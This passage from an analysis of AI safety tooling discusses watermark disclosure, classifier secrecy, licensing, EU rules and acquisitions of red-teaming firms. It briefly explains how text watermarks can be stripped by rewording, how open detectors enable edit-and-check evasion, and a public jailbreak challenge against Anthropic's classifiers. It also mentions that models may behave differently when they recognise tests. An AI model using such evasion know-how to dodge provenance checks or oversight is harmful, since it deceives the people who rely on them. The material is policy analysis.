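OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for the release. Nolan notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI among business customers, partly because of its reputation for strong safety controls, and that OpenAI was now giving everyone something similar to Anthropic's private classifiers. A company can have commercial reasons to open a tool as well as to close it. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire (2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on a company's competitive position as largely independent questions.

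### Watermarks and their detectors

OpenAI kept a text watermark private for much longer. This is a hidden statistical pattern that shows whether a particular AI model probably wrote something. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had had a watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text.

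That is a commercial reason. OpenAI also said at the time that people could remove the watermark by rewording the text with another model, and that watermarking could stigmatise people who write in a second language. These are reasons to doubt that a watermark would be useful or fair, not claims that releasing it would help attackers.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act then changed the decision. It took effect on 2 August 2026 and requires AI-generated text to carry a detectable mark of its origin (DLA Piper, 2026). In October, OpenAI began to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system is called textGrain and that business customers elsewhere can turn it on. OpenAI's tests still showed that editing can weaken the mark, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text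 In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026).

So OpenAI released the watermark while one of its technical objections still applied. The law also weakened the commercial objection, because users who dislike watermarks now have fewer alternatives. GeekWire counted 82 organisations that had signed the marking section of the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. OpenAI had to obey the law whatever it thought, so the release doesn't prove that it had mainly been worried about losing users. But its decision to turn the watermark on by default only in the EU suggests that it still has reservations.

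Google took a more open approach with SynthID, its family of watermarks. Google DeepMind described the text version in a 2024 paper, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has released code for it and uses it in its Gemini models. Anthropic could therefore adopt the method for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method in enough detail to show how closely it follows Kerckhoffs's principle.

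1. A language model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random.
2. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick. The choices still look random to a reader.
3. Someone with the key can check whether the words in a text match the picks that the key would have produced. The longer the text, the more confident the answer.

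Anthropic and Google can use the same published watermarking method because each has its own key. Knowing the method helps people avoid the watermark, but they hardly need it. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely but replacing every word will, which people could guess without knowing the method. Publishing the code is also of limited use for open models, because people who run them on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

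The companies are more careful with detectors. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) says access to its text detector starts with researchers. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and European civil society groups, as well as businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Such limits make sense for security, because if anyone could use a detector, a person could keep editing a text and checking it until the mark disappeared, which is the repeated attack that Swire described. Restricting access also limits the harm from careless accusations, because Anthropic's detector can show only that Claude was probably involved, not how much it wrote.

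Even so, OpenAI lets the public check images and, since July 2026, audio. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company marks images with SynthID through a partnership with Google. Anthropic got the text method from a published paper, whereas OpenAI needed Google's cooperation to use the image version. Sharing the image version only with partners may make it harder to defeat, and it also lets Google decide who can use it. Outsiders cannot tell from the arrangement how much each reason matters.

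### Anthropic's classifiers and METR's tasks

Anthropic has published the method behind its Constitutional Classifiers but kept the classifiers themselves private. Nolan describes them as small models that check a larger model's output against written rules. When Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices, it gave a general explanation for withholding safety material, citing both security and commercial reasons.

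Some evidence supports the security reason for keeping the classifiers private. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a hosted version for a week. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of the 339 got through every level. So a closed classifier can fail after enough attempts, but most participants did not defeat it in the time they had. The trial did not measure how much faster they would have been with the weights. In January 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper successor and again kept the classifiers private.

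The commercial reason is also plausible. If strong safeguards help Anthropic win business customers, as Nolan reports, publishing the classifiers would give rivals part of what attracts those customers. The security reason does not have to be an excuse, because it would still apply if Anthropic had no rivals. Confidential inspection can help outsiders judge how good the classifiers are, but it won't show why Anthropic withholds them.

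METR worries instead that the answers to its test tasks will end up in models' training data, so it publishes some tasks and keeps others private. A model that had memorised the answers would look more capable than it is, and one that recognised a test might behave differently from usual. No attacker is needed, because AI companies collect training text from the internet automatically and may pick up the tasks by accident. Epoch AI had the same concern about MirrorCode.

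METR is a non-profit and does not sell the tasks, so it has little commercial motive to keep them private, although a private collection does make an evaluator harder to replace. It was still using unpublished tasks in 2026. Fewer people can find faults in unpublished tasks, and even careful testers make mistakes, as Liu and colleagues found in their own grading programs. Publishing retired tasks would let others check METR's earlier work without spoiling its current tests.

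### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Anderson's argument assumes that developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it, though they never quite did. Anderson cites a 1980s study that found IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. AI has made the gap between finding flaws and fixing them much wider.

In November 2026 the technology site Clubic reported, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the number of flaws recorded that year had already passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 so far in 2026.

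Repairs have not kept up with the flaws that AI models find. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, which may be too low because some reports are recent and some fixes may not be in the ledger yet. Still, thousands of known flaws apparently remained unfixed.

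Suppose AI tools can find 40 flaws a month in the gateway with the source code and eight without it, and the small company's engineers can fix ten a month.

| | Code public | Code private |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the engineers can find in the first month | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws they can fix | 10 | 10 |
| Flaws attackers can find | 40 | 8 |

The engineers already know of more flaws than they can fix, so reports from outsiders add little. Attackers gain a lot from the source code because they can use any flaw that remains. This gives the company a real security reason to wait before publishing it. If the engineers could fix 40 flaws a month, that reason would largely disappear.

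The difference between 40 and eight may shrink as AI tools get better at analyzing programs without their source code. It is also smaller for a product that customers install, since an attacker has unlimited time to take a copy apart. Outsiders who send repairs with their reports would raise the number of fixes, as AISI did when it improved Petri.

AI also affects which flaws are worth fixing. Anderson describes an argument by the researcher Eric Rescorla that publishing and fixing flaws might do more harm than good. If a program has a huge number of unrelated flaws, removing one hardly slows attackers, while the announcement shows them how to break every copy that has not been updated. Others disagreed and argued for faster disclosure or making vendors liable.

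Rescorla's argument is weaker if different people keep finding the same flaws, and the duplicate reports sent to Linux suggest they now do. Attackers with the same AI tools will probably find those flaws too, so fixing them removes the flaws most likely to cause harm. The small company should therefore run the widely available tools on its gateway and fix what they find before publishing anything.

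After a tool's code is released, each fix is public too. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong, then look for users who have not updated. A developer with a handful of customers can call them before publishing a fix for a serious flaw, but one whose free gateway runs in thousands of unknown places needs an automatic way to deliver updates.

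## What Apache 2.0 permits and how it affects enterprise adoption

A company that wants to use someone else's safety tool usually needs its lawyers to approve the licence. Apache 2.0 was the most common licence in Agent Security Index's October count, and most legal departments already know it. Suppose the small company uses Apache 2.0 to release one part of its gateway, a guardrail library that finds and removes private data in an agent's messages. A library is code that other programs call, so companies that adopt this one will build it into their own products.

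### The terms of the licence

Under the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), everyone who contributes code to a program gives everyone who receives it a copyright licence that is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable. Recipients may copy, modify and distribute the code, and pass these rights on to others. The law-journal article *Licence Profile* finds this list of rights far less ambiguous under US law than the older BSD licence, which simply permits "redistribution and use".

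The licence deals with patents separately because a patent can cover what a program does even if nobody copies its code. Each contributor licenses only the patent claims that its own contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the program it contributed to. If the small company has patented its way of finding private data, users of the library need no further permission. The licence does not cover the company's unrelated patents or the patents of people who never contributed, who can still sue users.

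If a user of an Apache 2.0 program claims in a lawsuit against anyone, even in a counterclaim, that the program infringes a patent, the user loses the patent licence for that program on the day of filing. The copyright licence continues. A company counts as one user together with its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, so a lawsuit by the parent would end the patent licence for all of them. The same definition applies to contributors. A large firm considering buying a small company that has contributed code should therefore ask its lawyers whether the purchase might bring the large firm's own patents under the licence.

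A user who passes the code on must also include a copy of the licence, mark any files they changed, and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source code. If the developer supplied a NOTICE file, the user must reproduce its attributions too. As with other permissive licences, users may sell modified code or keep it private, as the Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* confirms. They may also put different terms on their changes, or on the modified program as a whole.

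The licence gives no right to use the developer's name or logo, except to describe where the code came from. For example, the foundation says a firm may sell "SuperWonderServer powered by Apache" but not "Apache SuperWonderServer". A rival could sell a copy of the small company's library, but only under another name.

Finally, the developer provides the code "as is". Users decide whether it suits their purpose and bear the risk. Contributors owe no damages if the library fails, unless they have agreed otherwise in writing or the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

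### What the developer can change later

The small company cannot withdraw a version it has already released. *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2005) compares an open-source project to a landowner who lets hikers use a path and may later fence it off, but adds that project leaders probably can't make existing licensees accept new terms. So a firm that built version 1 of the library into a product can keep selling that product, and copying and changing version 1.

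The company can release its own code in version 2 under any terms it likes, but outside contributions can complicate this. Lerner and Tirole point out that thousands of people own parts of Linux, and that changing its licence would probably require all of their consent. Apache 2.0 makes the change easier because contributions arrive under the same licence unless the contributor states otherwise, and that licence lets anyone put new terms on a modified version. The company could therefore include outsiders' code in a proprietary version 2, and competitors could include it in their own proprietary products, as long as they kept the contributors' notices.

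The makers of the search engine Elasticsearch used this freedom in 2021. They replaced Apache 2.0 with terms that stop others from selling the software as a managed service (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, 2026). The change led to a fork called OpenSearch, one of three such cases in Foster's *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024). The fork was lawful because the earlier version stayed under Apache 2.0. But the license doesn't entitle users to fixes for old code, and users of a security tool can't safely go without fixes for long.

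### One library's path through a company

A firm that sells recruitment software might want to add the library to an AI agent that screens job applications. Its lawyers would first check whether Apache 2.0 is on their list of approved licences. Google publishes its list, which groups licences by what they require of the company. Apache 2.0 and MIT are in the "notice" group, and Google can use software from that group in any product as long as it includes the required notices.

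Google requires separate approval for each use of a licence that is not on its list. This should discourage a safety developer from writing its own terms, such as Apache 2.0 plus a ban on use in surveillance. Google does accept one licence with a moral condition, the JSON License, which adds to the MIT licence a requirement to use the software "for Good, not Evil". A new condition would probably need review by each customer's lawyers.

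The firm then checks the patent terms. It gets a patent licence from contributors but risks losing it if any company in its group brings a patent suit over the library. Lawyers read such clauses closely because some are broader. Google, for example, bars the Watcom licence, under which any patent suit against the software company Sybase or a contributor ends the user's rights, even if the suit concerns unrelated software. Google accepts Apache's clause, which covers only suits over the same program. The firm may still search for patents held by outsiders if it considers the risk serious.

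The engineers then change the library to recognise national insurance numbers. They can keep this change private and combine the library with the firm's secret code. A problem could arise if the product also contains code under version 2 of the GPL. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, considers Apache 2.0 compatible with version 3 but not with version 2, partly because of Apache 2.0's patent termination clause.

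Some customers install the recruitment software on their own servers, so the firm is redistributing the library and has to include the licence and notices. Companies often gather these in one long file, like the one Verizon publishes for its Gizmo app on Android. When customers only use the software through a website, the firm doesn't distribute the library, so it doesn't have to send them any notices.

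### The same steps under other licences

The MIT licence passes review almost as easily as Apache 2.0. It is much shorter, and users who pass the code on only have to keep the copyright notice and licence text. The review is most likely to stall on patents, which the licence never mentions. Its permission to "use" and "sell" the software may imply a patent licence, but Snyk, a software security company, calls the patent rights under MIT more ambiguous than those under Apache. A cautious firm might ask the small company for a separate written promise about patents.

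Company policies often rule out AGPL code from the start. Google's *AGPL Policy* bars it from all the company's products and requires engineers to get authorisation before installing an AGPL program on a work laptop. Google fears that one careless use could oblige it to publish the source code of a service such as Search or Gmail. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* tells engineers to assume they may not use AGPL code, though the company has approved a few exceptions. The concern extends beyond internet companies. Power Home Remodeling's *The AGPL license* also asks engineers to keep AGPL code out of the company's products.

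The programmer DeVault, in *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, argues that Google exaggerates the duty. If Google Maps stored its data in an AGPL database program, he says, Google would have to publish its changes to the database but not the code of Maps. The licence text, as Synopsys quotes it, does place the network duty on people who modify the program. However, a database runs as a separate program, while a guardrail library becomes part of the product that calls it. Lawyers are more likely to treat the library and the product as one work, which would put the whole product under the AGPL. The small company's gateway runs separately, so it is closer to DeVault's example, but a firm with a blanket ban on AGPL software would still reject it.

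Such a ban does little harm to a company that has alternatives. A Google manager told The Register (2011) that the policy was "really about saving engineering time" and that Google already had software that did the same jobs. Buyers of safety tools are in much the same position today, because they can choose among many free gateways with Apache or MIT licences.

A noncommercial licence would end the recruitment firm's review immediately, since the firm wants to sell its product. Google treats all its work, including research, as commercial, so its staff may not use code under these licences. Google also bars the Business Source License, whose restrictions lapse on a stated date. Power Home Remodeling, by contrast, has approved some source-available licences after reviewing them individually.

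| Step | Apache 2.0 | MIT | AGPL | Noncommercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved licences | Usually passes | Usually passes | Often fails | Usually fails |
| Patent check | Express licence, with a termination clause | No mention of patents | Express licence | Varies |
| Modification | Changes can stay private | Changes can stay private | Network users of a changed version can ask for its source | Only for noncommercial purposes |
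| Inclusion in a product | Product keeps its own terms | Product keeps its own terms | May bring the product under the AGPL | Not in a product for sale |
| Redistribution | Licence, notices and marks on changed files | Copyright notice and licence text | Source code under the AGPL | Not for commercial purposes |

When a developer offers the same code under two licences, Google's engineers take the less restrictive one. If the choice is between the AGPL and a paid commercial licence, a firm that bans the AGPL has to pay or use different software.

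### Studies of licences and adoption

If permissive licences cause fewer problems in legal review, tools released under them should attract more users. Researchers have looked for this effect for over twenty years, mostly in public project data rather than companies' own records.

Lerner and Tirole studied 38,610 projects on SourceForge, an open-source hosting website, as they stood in May 2002. They compared activity rankings, numbers of registered developers and numbers of reported bugs for the roughly 10,000 projects that showed some activity. They counted bug reports as a sign of success because busy programs with many users tend to get more of them. Projects with less restrictive licences generally did better on these measures, even after Lerner and Tirole adjusted for characteristics such as subject and intended audience.

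Lerner and Tirole urge caution because different kinds of project choose different licences. Programming tools tended to have permissive licences, while games and desktop programs tended to have restrictive ones. Programming tools might attract more contributors under any licence, since their users can write code. The sample contained only 301 projects with an Apache licence, and none can have used version 2.0, which came out in 2004.

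*Impacts of License Choice and Organizational Sponsorship on User Interest* (Stewart, Ammeter and Maruping, 2006) tracked how many people subscribed to each of 138 projects in an online directory. Projects with nonrestrictive licences gained more interest over time. Those that also had a non-profit sponsor gained the most, which is encouraging for tools like Inspect and Petri. The study found no significant overall difference in development activity between restrictive and nonrestrictive licences. Subscribing takes far less commitment than installing a program in a bank, so these results are at best a rough guide to enterprise use.

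Findings conflict on how licences affect contributors. *Open source software* (Fershtman and Gandal, 2007) found much higher output per contributor under less restrictive licences in 71 SourceForge projects. Colazo and Fang (2009) compared 62 projects on the same site and found more developers and more coding under restrictive licences. A literature review, *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), concludes that copyleft may reduce user interest but attracts people who value contributing for its own sake. For the small company, which wants customers as well as contributors, the effect on users probably matters more than the effect on contributors.

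In the largest study so far, Jahanshahi and colleagues looked for licence files in 131 million public projects and found none in 83% of them. They then examined about 23,600 projects that had switched between permissive and restrictive licences, comparing the year after each project adopted its first licence with the year after it adopted its latest. Comparing each project with itself controls for traits that stay constant, such as its subject.

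Projects that switched to a permissive licence had about 10% higher odds of gaining other projects that use their code than projects that switched the other way. Other effects depended on the programming language. Python projects that became permissive had about twice the odds of adding files, while C and C++ projects had about 23% lower odds of increasing their rate of changes. The models explained only 2% to 9% of the variation in outcomes, so most of it had other causes.

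This method still can't isolate the licence's effect on adoption. A project may change its licence because it has a new owner, a new competitor or no money, and any of these could affect adoption directly. The study compares two groups of projects that switched licences, but none that kept theirs. It also counts only public projects as downstream users, so a hospital that installed the small company's library would not be counted. Randomly assigning licences to similar new tools could isolate the effect, but developers are unlikely to give up the choice.

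### Five testing tools

Tools for testing AI systems show how hard it is to judge a licence's effect from a tool's popularity. The figures below come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took them on 9 November from GitHub, where the projects publish their code.

| Tool | Main use | Backer | Licence | GitHub stars | Latest release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
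| Promptfoo | Testing and attacking AI applications during development | OpenAI | MIT | 26,998 | 25 October |
| garak | Scanning models for weaknesses | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 9,967 | 16 October |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Attacking agents and scanning the software around them | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 7,447 | 5 November |
| PyRIT | Scripting attacks that last several turns | Microsoft | MIT | 4,777 | 4 September |
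| Inspect | Evaluating models and agents | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 3,209 | 7 November |

A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite research that treats stars as a sign of community approval, and they may well be one, but they are a poor sign of enterprise use. The count includes students who star a tool and never run it, and it may miss a bank that runs the tool every night. People can also buy stars. Inspect has the fewest stars of the five, yet Apollo Research gave up its own framework for it and METR built its evaluation platform on it.

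The table gives no reason to prefer Apache 2.0 to MIT, since the tools in first, fourth and fifth place by stars all use MIT. It also can't show that permissive licences cause adoption, because all five tools have one. The tools also have well-known backers, whose names and staff probably attract users, though Promptfoo had its own audience before OpenAI acquired it.

Promptmap is the only one of the directory's ten open testing tools with a copyleft licence, the GPL. It has 1,294 stars. Its developers have published no formal release, and by November its code had not changed for almost a year. Either could explain its low star count. AgentDojo, an MIT-licensed tool from ETH Zurich, has even fewer stars.

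### What the licence does not supply

After its lawyers approve the library, the recruitment firm still needs to know who will fix it. Apache 2.0 does not oblige anyone to answer questions or fix faults, and a tool's licence can remain valid after its developers leave, as happened with LLM Guard. An open licence on the code also does not make every related service free. Promptfoo's code is under the MIT licence, but Agent Security Index reports that Promptfoo's free edition allows only 10,000 test prompts a month.

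The firm also needs to know whether the library is secure. AI-Infra-Guard would pass a licence review easily, but its developers warn that its web interface has no authentication, so a company that put it on the open internet would let strangers use it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses security separately from licensing. Its article on the *Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes to assess whether open-source software meets security requirements. Manufacturers that use such software in their products could then use the results in their own checks.

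If the library misses an applicant's medical record and the agent emails it to a stranger, the firm will usually have no claim against the developers under Apache 2.0. The firm may be able to buy protection, because the license lets anyone who redistributes the code charge for support, a warranty or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover a customer's losses. The seller makes the promise only on its own behalf and must protect the other contributors from any claims that result. One large claim could ruin a company with four engineers, so it would need insurance before offering much cover.

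The licence also does not show that the library works. It makes testing easier, because outsiders may run and change the code without asking, and it does not forbid them to publish the results, as some commercial software contracts do. Somebody still has to do the tests, preferably on messages like those the firm's own agent sends.

### Suppliers to high-risk systems in the EU

If the recruitment firm sells in the European Union, it must also comply with the AI Act, which classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. The firm must therefore meet requirements such as those on risk management, documentation and human oversight. To do so, it may need information about components that other companies made.

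Article 25(4) of the Act, as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, requires a company that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with that system's maker. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The article exempts those who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

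Under the exemption, the small company would not have to sign an agreement with every company that makes a high-risk system and downloads its library. The recruitment firm would still have to meet its own duties. It would have to work out from the public code and documents whatever a paid supplier would have to tell it, and might prefer the paid supplier for that reason. Recital 89 of the AI Act encourages open-source developers to publish documentation such as model cards, which describe how a model was built and tested. A developer that wants customers like the recruitment firm should probably publish such documentation even though the law does not require it.

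Apache 2.0, MIT and the AGPL should all qualify for the exemption. The Act, as quoted by the European Commission site Interoperable Europe, describes a free and open-source licence as one that lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the software. The description also covers licences that require credit or the same terms for later versions. A noncommercial licence doesn't fit the description because it restricts how people can use the software.

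The small company could be exempt while it only gives the library away, and lose the exemption when it starts to sell support. Recital 103 of the Act excludes from the exemption AI components that a developer sells or earns money from in other ways, including through technical support, except in dealings between very small businesses. Publishing code in an open repository does not count as earning money from it. Losing the exemption may matter little in practice, since a paying customer would expect a written contract anyway.

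It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers guardrail classifiers than ordinary code, because it covers components but does not list AI models, and a classifier is both a model and a component of a larger system. If a classifier is derived from a general-purpose model, as gpt-oss-safeguard is, it is also unclear whether it is still a general-purpose model itself. The recruitment firm could not escape its duties by making its whole product open source, either. The Act has a separate exception for open-source AI systems, but *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that this exception does not apply to high-risk systems.

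## Where bargaining power comes from once the code is public

If the small company publishes its gateway under an open-source licence, it permanently loses exclusive access to that version. In Anton and Yao's 2002 model, a seller who has disclosed everything earns nothing. But that seller had only know-how to offer, while a software company may also have customers, a running service, experienced staff and a recognised name.

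### What a buyer would have to replace

A buyer should pay no more for the company than it would spend to get the same result on its own. Suppose a software firm wants to sell the gateway to its own customers and is considering buying the company. The amounts below are invented.

| What the buyer would have to do alone | Code private | Code public under Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a comparable program | $2m | $0 |
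| Hire and train people to maintain it | $3m | $3m |
| Go without sales in the meantime | $6m | $3m |
| Win over the company's customers | $4m | $4m |
| **Total** | **$15m** | **$10m** |

Publishing the code reduces the buyer's maximum price by a third, partly because the buyer can start selling sooner. But the figures in the table apply only if the company has the same customers either way. If the free code attracted enough users to raise the customers' value from $4m to $12m, the total with public code would be $18m, and the company would have gained leverage by publishing. If it attracted nobody, publishing would have lowered the buyer's maximum price by $5m with no offsetting gain.

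A restrictive licence can preserve some of the code's own value. Under a noncommercial licence, for example, a business can read the code but has to buy permission to use it. To sell that permission, the developer needs commercial rights to every part of the program, so it has to ask outside contributors to grant them. Some contributors will not want to do unpaid work that only the developer may sell.

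Other assets keep their value under any licence. One is a gated service, a hosted component that users need and that the developer can charge for, limit or switch off. Private data can matter as much. After a year of use, the small company might have thousands of examples of agents misbehaving and of harmless requests that its gateway wrongly blocked. A rival that copied the code would have to collect its own examples, though customers' contracts may limit how the company can use the ones it has.

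The company also keeps its trademark, so a rival has to sell the copy under an unknown name. Its engineers are valuable to a buyer because they know why the code works as it does, but the buyer may be able to hire them one by one without buying the company. Finally, the company controls the official version, so a firm that forks the gateway has to add each later security fix to its copy or write its own. This control gives the company little leverage if the outside contributors prefer the fork.

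### OpenHunterAI's noncommercial licence

OpenHunterAI, a scanner from an abandoned start-up, became public in September 2026 without most of these assets. Its PolyForm Noncommercial licence lets people use, change and share the code for any noncommercial purpose. It expressly covers use by charities, schools, public research bodies and governments, however they are funded. Businesses can ask for a separate commercial licence. A university could therefore scan its systems for free, but the recruitment firm would have to pay. Because the public licence excludes commercial use, OpenHunterAI is source-available rather than open source.

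The licence preserves a legal right to charge, but that right is worth only what a business would pay rather than use an alternative. Garak and Promptfoo are free for commercial use, and coding agents have made it cheaper to write a new scanner. An abandoned start-up is also unlikely to have a hosted service or support team to offer with the licence. The offer of a commercial licence doesn't show that anyone has bought one.

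OpenHunterAI also has a documented fault that could make a failed scan look clean. This is serious in a safety tool, because users may think that a scan that stopped halfway checked everything and found nothing. OpenAI's Codex Security scanner guards against this. According to Socket's package directory page *@openai/codex-security*, an incomplete scan returns a different exit code from a successful one, so an automated system cannot take it for a pass.

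Public code lets outsiders find and repair a fault like OpenHunterAI's, but the noncommercial licence discourages the companies with the most engineers from doing so. They may need permission even to test the scanner at work. A business that bought a licence would also want to know who would repair the fault, because unless the contract included support, the business might have to do it.

### The gated part of Codex Security

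In late July 2026 OpenAI open-sourced part of Codex Security, which uses AI models to look for software flaws, tries to reproduce them and proposes fixes. It mostly examines ordinary programs, so it is not AI safety tooling in the sense used here, but a safety developer could also release part of a product's code and keep the rest private.

Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI* (2026) lists what OpenAI released under Apache 2.0: a command-line program, a kit for building scans into other software, the formats for the results, and the instructions that tell a model how to scan. The models that do the analysis stayed on servers that OpenAI controls.

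At launch, people also needed OpenAI's permission to use the program and the kit. OpenAI's *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI* described both as a beta that required access, and *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reported that only approved customers could get it. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, called the release "distribution, not openness" in *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path*. He expected the free program to become part of companies' routine checks on new code, while OpenAI kept the model and the billing relationship.

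The published code could not scan anything without access, but a user could still read and change the program, check it for security problems, and reuse OpenAI's scan instructions in another project.

The restriction soon loosened, and version 0.1.14, dated 16 August, can send the analysis to models from other suppliers. Its documentation, as reproduced by Socket, includes sample commands for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for Qwen3, an open-weight model. Other companies' models can therefore follow the published instructions too, although they may find fewer flaws than OpenAI's.

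It is less clear whether someone who uses another supplier still needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says the package is public but running scans requires Codex Security access. OpenAI's *Codex Security TypeScript SDK* repeats the requirement and explains how to set up the other suppliers. The Apache licence lets users remove any check from their own copy of the program, but not one on OpenAI's servers.

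OpenAI still sells a hosted version, which connects to a customer's code on GitHub, examines new changes as they arrive and tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, customers pay by the amount of text the models process, and scanning pauses when their funding runs out.

The small company could copy this arrangement by publishing the gateway and hosting a classifier for difficult requests. A gated service gives its owner leverage only while users have no good substitute. The company would therefore have less leverage than OpenAI, because customers could replace its classifier with a free one such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

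### Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI

The sale of Promptfoo tests more directly the claim that open code destroys a seller's leverage. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024, and its main testing program is under the MIT licence. Promptfoo's project page lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its users. OpenAI could have kept using the program, changed it and even sold it without paying anyone, but it announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying the company.

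Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the parties did not disclose the terms of the acquisition. The investment research firm Sacra puts Promptfoo's value at about $85.5 million in July 2025, when it raised $18.4 million from investors. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites a valuation of $119 million from the data company PitchBook. Investors set these valuations in a funding round, and OpenAI may have paid more or less than either.

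Promptfoo kept several things to sell. Sacra describes its business as open-core, meaning the basic program was free and the company charged for additions. Customers paid for shared dashboards, employee access controls, compliance reports, managed installation and support. They also paid for test requests beyond the free monthly limit. This charge covered the extra computing costs of inventing attacks and grading the answers under heavy use.

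The free program attracted potential buyers for these additions. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* (2026) gives a lower total of more than 150,000 developers. Neither figure is a count of paying users. But the acquisition gave OpenAI two things it could not have got from the public code: an introduction to many large companies and a team of 23 people who already knew the product.

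The sale therefore disproves the strongest form of the claim, since a company with open code found a buyer that could have used the code for free. It doesn't show how much leverage Promptfoo lost by opening its code. If Promptfoo had kept the code closed, it might have been able to charge more for its program, or it might never have found 350,000 users.

OpenAI said it would continue building the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo said Promptfoo would remain open source and keep working with models from many companies. None of these promises specified a licence or a time period.

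So far, OpenAI has kept them. By mid-April the project page described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, and in November Agent Security Index found the same licence and recent work on the code. OpenAI has also tied Promptfoo to its other products. Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex Security SDK* explains how to run Codex Security scans from within Promptfoo.

The biggest change came in June, when OpenAI began to close Evals, its hosted testing product. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI's guide of 3 June, recommends the open-source Promptfoo as a replacement. It describes how to recreate the tests by hand and warns that some scores may differ. According to Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, existing users had read-only access to their Evals data from 31 October, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. Gonzales adds that a company's release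 process might still report success if a test never ran, a risk much like the one shown by OpenHunterAI's failed scan.

The closure also shows that a developer has much more power over users of a hosted service than over users of open code. OpenAI could switch off Evals for everybody, but it cannot switch off the copies of Promptfoo people have already installed. If OpenAI abandoned Promptfoo, users could fork it, although they would have to replace anything that runs on Promptfoo's own servers.

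Sacra also sees a risk that companies using models from several suppliers will doubt the neutrality of a testing program owned by one of those suppliers, and choose an independent one. Anthropic answered a similar concern about Petri by giving up ownership of it. OpenAI has kept Promptfoo, so it has an incentive to keep supporting rival models as long as it wants customers who use them, but also a reason to make its own models the easiest to use.

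### Other acquisitions

Developers of closed tools find buyers too. Agent Security Index lists SPLX, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode as commercial platforms for testing AI systems. The security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and Anaconda, which distributes data science software, announced in August 2026 that it was acquiring Enkrypt AI. On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed to buy Dreadnode, but the deal had not closed by 9 November. Guardrails AI, by contrast, had published its code before Harvey bought the company.

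Sacra suggests that large security vendors buy companies that specialize in AI so that they can add the product to a package their customers already pay for. Its examples are Check Point's purchase of Lakera, Cisco's of Robust Intelligence, and SentinelOne's agreement to buy Prompt Security. A Cisco customer can then add a testing tool without assessing a new supplier. A buyer with this motive wants a working product and people to maintain it, and may not care much that others can read the code.

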